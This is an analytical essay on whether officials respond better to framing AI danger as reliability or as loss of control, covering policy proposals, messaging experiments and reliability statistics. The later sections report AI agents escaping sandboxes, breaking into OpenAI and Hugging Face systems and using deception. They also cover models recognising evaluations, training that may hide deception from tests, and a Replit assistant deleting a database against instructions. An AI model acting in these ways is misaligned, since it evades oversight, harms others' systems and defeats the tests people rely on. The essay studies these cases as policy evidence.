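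The auditor may therefore arrive a month before the standards. That could be useful, since someone with auditing experience can say which rules are possible to check. But it also invites a conflict of interest. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, writes in *Fortune* that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it evaluates controls it helped to design (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She adds that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide it, but the gap she points out is real. Whether audits catch dangerous faults or mainly reassure people is a separate question from why the signatories liked them.

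Officials had reasons to like these remedies. They cost the government almost nothing, and many developers already have internal safety teams, as Crowell & Moring observe. The Accord also suited the president, who stressed self-regulation over government rules on the day he signed it, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). His predecessor had taken the same approach in 2023, when he brokered voluntary safety commitments from AI companies.

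The signatories did not need to agree about the danger either. The Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) reported the December deadlines alongside warnings from AI leaders and experts that AI could escape human control and perhaps destroy humanity. It noted that Trump does not share those fears and says nobody can put the brakes on development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei could sign because he worries about such outcomes, while Trump could sign because the controls do not slow development.

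### The developer answers for its product

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and the head of the federal personnel office. It held its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that, according to the White House, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The 120 days run out in mid-February 2027.

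The force did send AI companies a warning that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". In its first case, AI agents from Anthropic had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August (MeriTalk, 2026, citing *The New York Times*). Clayton said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, repair their systems and prevent a repeat. Asked in a television interview on 17 October about AI products that hack government or private websites, he said, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

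Clayton rejected what Stone calls the accidental story, in which a machine ran amok and nobody is to blame, and told the inadvertent one instead. His rule is practical because the government can hold Anthropic responsible without finding out why the agents filled in the forms. For the same reason, the rule doesn't help anyone discover whether Anthropic could have steered them. Clayton also wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" without holding companies back from developing the technology.

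Michael is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and *jailbreaks*, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Clayton says the force is considering making reports mandatory, as several states already have. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. These incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, a category that would not have covered the visa forms. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

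A reporting duty can cover loss of control more easily than a test can, because the law only has to describe the event, not predict it. Its usefulness depends on where legislators set the threshold. If they require reports only of injuries, officials will miss most of the warnings, but if they require a report of every jailbreak, officials will receive far more than they can read.

Clayton's two demands are also in tension. A company that must pay for whatever it reports has a reason to define incidents narrowly and report them slowly. American aviation dealt with this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect confidential safety reports. A pilot who files one within ten days can generally avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The force could offer AI companies similar protection, but Clayton would then find it harder to say that each one answers for its product.

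### Proposals that would let someone stop a model

Two drafts in Congress go further than the Accord by allowing the government to block a model. One comes from Senate negotiators led by John Thune, the majority leader, with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Stan, citing Reuters, writes that the September draft would create a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the safety tests, and had published no text.

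The duty of care comes from product law and depends on the reliability framing. The power to block goes beyond the remedies that framing normally brings, and works somewhat like a licence that a company holds until the government objects. Cruz wrote that he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which most people would call misuse. The draft therefore borrows from several framings, though none of the public descriptions covers machines pursuing their own aims.

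Anthropic's private draft bill explicitly covers loss of control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the company has shared it with members of Congress. Most of the bill fits the reliability framing. Large developers would test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review the developers and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists.

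To stop a model, the government would have to foresee, in the near term, either damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that its developer can no longer control. The Commerce Department would then need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. Baker Botts points out that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage on that scale, although the test concerns future risk.

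The company that would be subject to these limits wrote them, which is a good reason to read them sceptically. Some of the limits also protect officials. A Commerce Secretary who asks a judge to stop one model shares the decision with the court and can lift the order later, both of which would be harder for an official who pauses the whole industry. The draft turns loss of control from a reason to stop AI development into one of three grounds for an injunction against a product, and a lawyer in any regulatory agency would know how to begin such a case. Proving in court that a model is about to escape would be harder, and proving it in time would be harder still.

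### What state committees recommended

State governments faced less pressure to respond to a crisis when they studied AI. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed reports, mostly from 2024, by AI committees in 18 states and found that the possibility of slowing or refusing AI adoption was "largely absent". The committees recommended teaching people about AI, assessing risks before and after deployment, keeping humans involved in decisions and making systems more transparent.

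Migineishvili and colleagues connect this with the legal scholar Margot Kaminski's criticism of risk regulation. Kaminski argues that officials who ask how to reduce a technology's risks have already assumed that people will adopt it. A precautionary approach would instead make the technology's promoters prove that its benefits justify its use.

The researchers also compared the risks in the reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a database drawn from 65 documents that classify AI risks. Of those documents, 48% discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, but none of the state reports did. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 57% of the documents and in 13% or 16% of the reports (the paper's text and table differ). The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because those documents are meant to list risks, while state committees had many other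 things to cover.

Another figure complicates the idea that officials prefer the reliability framing. Only 22% of the state reports mentioned systems that lack capability or robustness, the central worry of that framing, compared with 56% of the documents. Committees wrote far more about discrimination, privacy and systems that perform worse for some groups, yet they also proposed risk assessments and transparency. At least in these states, officials who started from fairness arrived at much the same remedies as officials who start from accidents, so the remedies may be popular more because they are convenient than because of the framing.

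The finding about slowing adoption has limits too. It rests on the researchers' reading of the reports, and they give no count for it. Eleven of the committees wanted to promote economic growth, and ten wanted to improve government services with AI, so few had reason to consider refusing it. Declining to buy a chatbot for a state agency is also a much smaller step than halting the training of frontier models, which a state could hardly do alone. Industry had a strong voice in some of the discussions. New Jersey's committee drew more than half of its 35 outside contributors from industry, and it warned in its report against waiting to adopt generative AI because "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay".

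## Do officials respond better to it?

The reasons above explain why officials might prefer the reliability framing, but don't show that they do. If they do, an official who hears AI danger described as a reliability problem should be more likely to act than a similar official who hears it described as loss of control. People who brief governments often have firm opinions about this, but their meetings differ in too many ways to settle the question. A briefer who mentioned extinction may have been less experienced than one who talked about reliability, or may have met a senator on a bad day.

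Researchers deal with this problem by randomly assigning people in a large group to different messages and comparing what they do afterwards. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the message. Two such experiments on AI involved officials, but neither compared reliability with loss of control. The experiments that mention extinction used members of the public.

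### Emails to 7,300 state legislators

The larger experiment on officials took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Each of the six versions of the email told a story, gave expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only introduced the think tank and linked to its website. Each also stressed either technological competition or ethical implications.

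The stories included the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Schiff and Schiff then counted how many legislators clicked the links and how many registered for, or attended, a webinar in December 2021. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails and stories raised it by 34%, a gap small enough that they call the two equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others.

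The economic frame did no better than the ethical one in either party. That surprised Schiff and Schiff, because so much official talk about AI concerned innovation. It is also slight evidence against the idea that officials mainly respond to what already sounds like government business, since competition with China was the more established subject. Legislators engaged more in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet passed any law on AI.

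The Williams story is the closest the experiment came to a reliability message, though the emails presented such cases as a matter of ethics. None of the descriptions of the experiment mentions a message about machines escaping control, so the result can't show which of the two framings works better. It does suggest that a message about a concrete failure can hold a legislator's attention as well as one about a foreign rival. Stories may help on other subjects too. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) reports similar research at Penn State that was unrelated to AI.

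"Equally engaged" also needs some care, because an experiment can miss a real difference that is too small for its size. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. Under those conventions,

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of offices that respond and n is the number that receive each frame. If half of the 7,300 offices received each frame, n is 3,650. The response rates below are assumptions for illustration and do not come from the experiment.

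| Assumed response rate | Smallest difference between frames likely to show up | Relative to the response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 percentage points | 29% |
| 10% | 2.0 percentage points | 20% |
| 20% | 2.6 percentage points | 13% |

At a 5% response rate, the experiment could easily have missed one frame working a fifth better than the other, or even a difference about as large as the effect of adding expert information. The finding rules out a very large advantage for either frame but not a modest one, which would still matter to an advocate with hundreds of offices to visit.

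Clicking also takes little effort. A legislator, or an aide who handles the inbox, can open a fact sheet out of curiosity and never think about it again. The experiment measured attention, which a campaign needs first, but it did not measure votes or bills.

### A campaign that said "extinction"

ControlAI, which wants to prohibit superintelligence, has raised the risk of extinction with lawmakers directly. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of them publicly backed the group's campaign, acknowledging a concern that AI could cause human extinction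 and calling for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems.

People had warned ControlAI at the outset that lawmakers would never support wording that strong, but about two dozen did. Even if the group overcounted and the true figure was half that, the claim that direct language always fails would be wrong. The result also agrees with the 2023 account of meetings with congressional staffers, who rarely laughed. García Martínez judged lawmakers by what they did afterwards, such as signing publicly, introducing a colleague or offering to host an event.

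The campaign can't show whether warning officials about extinction works better or worse than warning them about accidents, because nobody received a different briefing for comparison. The parliamentarians had also agreed to a 45-minute meeting about AI, and those who thought the subject silly had presumably declined. A third of those who accepted may therefore be a very small share of those invited.

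The pitch also combined the loss-of-control framing with other arguments. García Martínez found that simply claiming AI could wipe out humanity invites the reply "How so?", so she preferred to show lawmakers the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company chiefs gave that warning themselves, and let them read the list of names. She then asked why AI should be exempt from the safety standards that apply to bridges, medicines and aircraft, which is a reliability argument. She also brought newspaper articles and a YouGov poll, commissioned with ControlAI, in which 87% of British respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Lawmakers who signed might have been persuaded by Geoffrey Hinton's signature, the comparison with aircraft or the poll.

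Lawmakers also signed something milder than what ControlAI wants. Supporters of the campaign had only to ask for targeted regulation. The group's full programme includes licences for training large models and a regulator that could prohibit superintelligence, according to replies to readers of *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* on LessWrong (leticiagarcia, 2025). Lawmakers may have found an alarming description of the problem easier to accept because the request that came with it sounded ordinary.

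According to the same replies, a lawmaker's party made less difference than their background, such as whether they had worked on regulation before. ControlAI has since taken its briefings to Washington, but its count of them doesn't include how many attendees agreed.

The report is more informative about what lawmakers misunderstood. Some assumed that if an AI system does something, an engineer must have programmed it to do so, and García Martínez had to explain that these systems learn their behaviour in training. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks, since "That is what boards are for!" A briefing about accidents and audits could go very well with any of these lawmakers without correcting their mistaken beliefs. If listeners think an AI failure is a programmer's error, talk of better testing may even strengthen that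 belief. An official can therefore respond warmly to the reliability framing without learning what the speaker is worried about.

### What local officials wanted

A survey avoids some of the problems of a campaign because the researchers are not trying to win anyone over. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in American counties, towns and townships, conducted through CivicPulse, a nonprofit polling service. The first had 524 respondents in 2022, and the second had a new sample of 504 in 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, paid for the data.

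The officials considered policies that might benefit the country between 2025 and 2050, and their answers partly favor the reliability framing. A general proposal for regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair" drew 72% support. That was more than stricter requirements on AI in judicial decisions (55%) or audits of bias in hiring systems (52%), but less than stricter data privacy rules (80%) or retraining for workers who might lose their jobs to automation (76%).

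The parties differed on that promise too. Republicans supported it less than Democrats did, by roughly 0.6 points on a five-point scale after Hatz and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other differences. The parties did not differ significantly on data privacy. The word "fair" may have put some Republicans off, and an item that asked only about safe and robust systems might have divided the parties less. Because the item combines the reliability and rights framings, its score cannot be attributed to either one alone.

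The fifteen policies included nothing on halting AI development or keeping control of advanced systems, so the survey can't be used to compare those remedies with the familiar ones. In a small experiment, the researchers asked a randomly chosen group to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might still be alive in 2100, before asking whether AI's effect on the country up to then would be good or bad. The reminder moved the average answer 0.12 points towards a more favourable view on the five-point scale, which could easily be chance. It was only a sentence long and mentioned no danger, so the result is weak evidence of how officials would respond to a full briefing on catastrophe.

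Events appear to have moved officials much more. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the share who expected AI's effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The questions were identical in both surveys, so a change of wording doesn't explain the shift. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, though other things also happened that year.

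Another reason to be cautious about these officials' preferences is that just over half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and most thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. People in that position can approve of a policy without having considered what it would cost, who would run it or what it would replace.

### Messages tested on the public

Tests on the public are at best indirect evidence of how officials respond. Legislators pay attention to what voters care about, which is why ControlAI takes polls into its meetings. But a civil servant, unlike a voter, hears the same message as something that might add to next month's work.

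Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

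The researchers suggest that people turn away from reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers they have never experienced. These explanations come from older psychological research, and the study did not test them. If the third is right, it also counts against much of the reliability framing, since few people have experienced inadequate red-teaming. None of the six themes concerned accidents or testing, so the results don't show whether "AI accidents" would have done better than "extinction", which ranked at the bottom.

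The method also makes people choose a least compelling message even if they find all four alarming, so a theme can come last and still persuade people who hear it alone. The paper is a preprint from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and it aims to help mobilise the public behind AI regulation. But extinction is their gravest concern, and they had no obvious reason to want it to finish last.

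In a larger set of experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how warnings about extinction affect people's opinions. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total and published the results in *PNAS* in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or praised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them any less worried about immediate harms such as bias. In every condition, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

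These findings are compatible with the low ranking of existential risk in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, because a message can raise people's concern about something they still rank below their jobs. The experiments weaken the argument that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems. However, they measured concern after people had read a few headlines, and that concern may not lead them to act, for example by writing to a senator.

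A real incident occurred during the last test. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions to a script about AI risk. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

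By the second round, the details of the break-in at Hugging Face had become public. Engagious replaced the executives with an account of how OpenAI's model had left its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious calls the persuasive effect "sizable" and says that talk of future dangers no longer struck people as fearmongering.

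Several things besides the incident changed between the rounds. The second script included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument about AI making people stupid with one about AI being dehumanising, which scored better. The groups also met at different times, after different news. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants or name a sponsor, and focus groups are usually too small to support percentages. It is reasonable to think the incident helped, but these results don't show by how much.

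The result still bears on why accident language seemed to work. Sharkey recommended it partly because accidents had happened. In August 2026 the script described a real event as an escape, including the deception, and conservatives who had dismissed the executives' warnings took it seriously. They did mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the films seem to have helped them picture the danger rather than given them a reason to dismiss it. People may be persuaded because something has happened, whichever words the speaker uses for it. That would also help explain the Williams story's success with legislators.

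Engagious also found that participants in the first round supported all six policies it tested, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The six were government testing, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass their own laws and more local say over data centres. Conservatives disliked the phrase "more regulation" but were more receptive to the specific measures. If officials respond the same way, framing may matter less for winning support for testing or incident reports than for a pause, which was not among the six.

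### An experiment that would compare the two framings

None of these studies compared what officials did after seeing the reliability framing with what they did after seeing the loss-of-control framing. The nearest public evidence is the AI Policy Institute's poll, which asked voters about standards and about control using different types of questions. An experiment could make the comparison properly, and most of its parts already exist.

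The main difficulty in testing this is that a framing usually comes with a proposed remedy. If officials respond coolly to a briefing that describes loss of control and asks for a pause, they may be rejecting the description, the pause or both. An experiment should therefore vary the description and the remedy separately, using four briefs about one real event, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. All four would have the same length, messenger and agreed facts.

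| | The brief asks for outside audits and incident reports | The brief asks for power to halt training |
|---|---|---|
| The brief blames poor containment and missing procedures | The usual reliability pitch | The argument for grounding an aircraft type after a crash |
| The brief blames agents that sought a way out and makers who cannot set their aims | Close to what British lawmakers signed for ControlAI | The usual campaign for a pause |

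Researchers would send each legislative office one brief, chosen at random, with an offer of a meeting. If the briefs in the top row did better than those in the bottom row regardless of what they asked for, the description would explain the difference. If the briefs in the left column did better than those in the right column regardless of description, officials would be responding to the remedy, and much of the reliability framing's reputation would be due to the modest requests made with it.

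The number of available officials limits how small a difference such an experiment could detect. Emailing all 7,300 state legislators would put about 3,650 in each group, enough to detect a gap of two percentage points if one office in ten responds. Congress has only 535 members. If all of them took a meeting and a third agreed to act, as in ControlAI's campaign, researchers would probably miss any gap under 11 points. Had ControlAI split its 70 parliamentarians between two briefings, it could have reliably detected only a gap of about 32 points or more, such as a third signing after one briefing and nearly two thirds after the other. Surveys have the same limit. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Schiff analysed answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states. A survey of that size split between two framings would probably miss gaps smaller than about 25 points.

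In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, political scientist Adam Zelizer describes an experiment he ran while working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature. He met about 75 legislators and briefed each of them on four bills, chosen at random from a set of 16 real ones. This small group gave him about 300 briefed pairs of legislator and bill to compare with about 900 unbriefed ones. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports the experiment.

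A similar design could brief each legislator on several AI bills, some in reliability terms and some in loss-of-control terms, so that researchers could compare the same person's responses to both. But one briefing could affect responses to the next, a problem Zelizer's bills largely avoided. A legislator who has heard on Monday that AI agents may escape human control will still remember it on Tuesday, when a colleague's brief calls a similar event a containment failure. Researchers could randomise the order and analyse each legislator's first briefing separately, but that analysis would have fewer observations.

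Researchers should measure more than clicks. They could record who accepts a meeting, and who asks for legislative text, co-sponsors a bill or raises the subject at a hearing over the next six months. They should also find out what officials understood. A week after the briefing, an interviewer who doesn't know which brief an official received could ask what the worst outcome would be and whether more testing would prevent it. If officials who got the reliability brief accept more meetings but describe only software bugs, then the commenters who feared that "AI accidents" would hide the real claim were right.

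Legislators are the easiest officials to study, because their addresses and votes are public. Civil servants and defence personnel, who would do most of the work on AI danger, are harder to reach and appear in none of these experiments. Training courses and staff colleges might let researchers give the briefs to a class as an exercise and ask each participant which office should handle the problem, what it should do first and how much of its budget to spend. Classroom answers have no real consequences, so they would be weaker evidence than a vote, but they would come from civil servants and defence personnel themselves.

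Whoever runs such an experiment should publish the plan and measures in advance, and probably shouldn't have a side in the argument. Schiff and Schiff registered their study beforehand and sent their emails with a think tank they describe as non-partisan. Repeating the experiment would also be wise, since local officials changed their minds about regulation within a year, and a result from before the break-in at Hugging Face might have been out of date a month afterward.

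## Is the framing popular because it is accurate?

Officials may prefer the reliability framing because it is correct. Passenger jets, oil refineries and nuclear reactors all frightened people, and engineers made them much safer with tests, records and rules. If AI is the same kind of product, an official who asks for better testing may understand the danger better than a campaigner who talks about extinction. To judge whether it is, we need to know what engineers require before they call something reliable, and how much of that anyone has for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

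### What engineers need to know

A reliability claim has to be more specific than "the brakes are good." An engineer would say that on a lorry of up to 40 tonnes, on any paved road, the brakes will stop the vehicle within a stated distance and will fail less than once in ten million uses. This claim includes a set of operating conditions, a failure rate measured under those conditions, and a specification of what counts as a failure. It also requires the product to behave on the test track as it does on the road, which engineers seldom mention because brakes always do.

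In 2015 American regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. The test results were accurate but useless as a guide to what the cars emitted on the road, which was up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, the reliability engineers Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) applied their profession's rules to AI. They accept a reliability claim only if it defines failure, describes the operating conditions and includes documented evidence, and they treat that evidence as valid only while the conditions stay materially the same.

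Frontier models have only loose specifications. Developers publish long documents about how they want a model to behave, but "be helpful and avoid harm" is more like advice to a new employee than a measurable requirement such as a car's stopping distance. Pan and colleagues list the lack of an agreed definition of failure as their first challenge. They would count a correct answer as a failure if the model reached it by unsound reasoning. They would count it as a success if an agent noticed that it couldn't finish and asked a person for help, so a tester who marks only the final answer would get both cases wrong.

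The operating conditions are nearly as loosely defined, because users can type anything and agents work with whatever software they find. Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers retest the affected parts after every change to a model, its instructions or its tools.

Researchers have measured failure rates for a few narrow tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant tasks, such as looking things up on the web, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Over that period, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and some did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

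Their formula for consistency is useful for seeing what such scores can't show. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its score is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The researchers designed their score to measure predictability separately from ability. An agent that fails every time therefore scores a perfect 1, while one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64 and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. They left this problem, misalignment, out of their study.

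Failure rates in everyday use are even scarcer. News reports and incident databases record what went wrong but rarely how many times the system ran. Without that number nobody can calculate a failure rate, and Pan and colleagues decline to try. Their best data come from driverless cars, because companies testing in California had to report their mileage as well as each time a car left self-driving mode. Even in these data, Waymo's cars seemed to improve only slightly between December 2017 and November 2019, and when the engineers allowed for the unevenness of the monthly counts, they could not rule out chance.

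Frontier models also have trouble with the requirement that Volkswagen broke. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and genuine ones and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. A model that recognises a test when asked may not behave differently in it, and newer models may do better or worse. But nobody set out to give these models this ability, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the test.

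### What ten thousand clean tests prove

Suppose that testers run a model 10,000 times and see no failures. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a clean record, statisticians set that chance at 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000

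The testers can be 95% confident that the model fails no more than about 3 times in 10,000. If people use it a million times a day, that rate would mean up to about 300 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't establish that. To be equally confident that it would fail less than once a year at that level of use, the testers would need about 1.1 billion runs without a failure.

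Whether a company can accept 300 failures a day depends on whether the failures are badly formatted letters or agents breaking into other people's computers.

Engineers faced this difficulty long before chatbots. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating that rate through testing alone takes about three billion hours without such an error, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that no feasible amount of testing could measure software reliability at such levels. Running several independently written programs side by side doesn't solve the problem, they argued, because showing that the programs don't fail together takes just as much testing.

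Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by another route. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should expect only about an even chance of another 1,000 without one. Confidence in a much longer period has to come from something other than testing, such as a design simple enough to check line by line. Aviation regulators therefore examine how a company wrote its software as well as how the software performed. If they examined a frontier model, they would find numerical weights that nobody can check line by line.

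AI does have the advantage over aircraft of being easy to copy. A million copies could run for a total of three billion hours in 125 days. But the formula holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. Copies of one model share weights and therefore flaws, and Pan and colleagues report experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

### The argument that AI is normal

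In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for treating AI danger as the ordinary kind. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming actors in it. They use "normal" partly to describe present systems, partly to make a prediction and partly to give advice. They expect the large effects to take decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work, and they expect people to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. They regard superintelligence, as usually conceived, as an incoherent idea. They argue that if AI is normal, drastic measures that governments impose for fear of losing control of it will do harm.

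Narayanan and Kapoor both took part in the Princeton tests above, which found that AI often doesn't work well. Their optimism depends on people deciding when an AI system gets the chance to do something serious. A company that finds an agent unreliable with small refunds will not put it in charge of the accounts, so the worst errors should show up while they can still do little damage. Narayanan and Kapoor offer their view as the middle of the range of outcomes, attach no probabilities to it and don't claim to see beyond it.

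Bloomberg's editorial board took a similar view of the 2026 incidents that October, in an article that The Korea Times also ran as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*. The editors said follow-up analyses, which they didn't name, had traced the incidents less to "enigmatic new capabilities" than to "oversight and engineering flaws", which companies could address with better sandboxes (sealed environments for running untrusted software) and continuous monitoring. They still wanted Congress to require confidential reports of dangerous capabilities and to spend more on alignment research.

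Plenty of evidence supports officials who see AI danger as a reliability problem. An Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database after its user had told it not to. An ordinary quality inspector would be interested in both failures and wouldn't need a theory of superintelligence to understand them.

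### Is a foreseen disaster an accident?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objected to the word "accident", on which much of the reliability framing depends. He thought most of the danger of human extinction from AI came from neither bad luck, which "accident" suggests, nor a villain, which "misuse" suggests. Competing developers each accept some risk to everybody in return for a large gain to themselves, and the risk grows. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he told a commenter. He compared the problem to climate change, which nobody wants but nobody causes by mistake.

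Several commenters thought Krueger had misunderstood the word "accident". The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, while a "structural" problem sounds as if nobody did anything wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point. Another commenter gave the example of a driver who closes his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and crashes into a shop, which most people would still call an accident.

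The commenters were right about ordinary usage, and the head of the president's AI task force has since blamed developers for what their products do without needing a different word. But Krueger's point about causes still holds. More care will prevent the next disaster if the cause was one rushed designer, but if competition makes every designer rush, a company that takes more care falls behind while the others carry on. Aviation regulators deal with this by binding all airlines to the same rules. The reliability framing can do the same when it comes with compulsory rules, but a voluntary audit doesn't change the competition.

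In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in December 2025, a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer made a different objection, that AI companies leave out the most important part of the discipline. The essay gives the engineer's opinions, which the institute may not share. The highest yearly risk that a well-run refinery routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. When a hazard could kill thousands, the company must show that it has the risk under control before it can start.

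For AI, the engineer used a 2023 survey in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton had resolved to leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere exceeded 3 in a million. Five percent is nearly 17,000 times higher. The engineer admits that the comparison is rough, since it sets the total risk from a whole field against the yearly risk of one plant and ignores AI's benefits. The survey also collected opinions, while Compton's colleagues could calculate their risk from physics. Even so, a refinery would stop work over an expert estimate thousands of times above the threshold until somebody had better evidence.

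The same essay explains why test results may become less informative as companies respond to them. Engineers distinguish *evident* failures, such as a flat tyre, from *hidden* ones, such as a flat spare, which the driver discovers only when the spare is needed. Suppose a test catches a model deceiving its trainers, and the company trains the model until it passes. The model may have become honest, or it may have become better at hiding deception from that test. In the second case, the company's safety record improves even though an evident failure has become a hidden one.

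### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran in sandboxes and had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. They escaped, reached the internet, and broke into OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Early accounts made the Hugging Face incident sound like an accident. OpenAI said the models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and a Hugging Face employee who worked on that company's analysis thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Fuller reports followed on 26 August. OpenAI summarised its own in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation,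 separately published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three spent six days in total at OpenAI, took no payment and analysed more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, which did not cover the company's safeguards.

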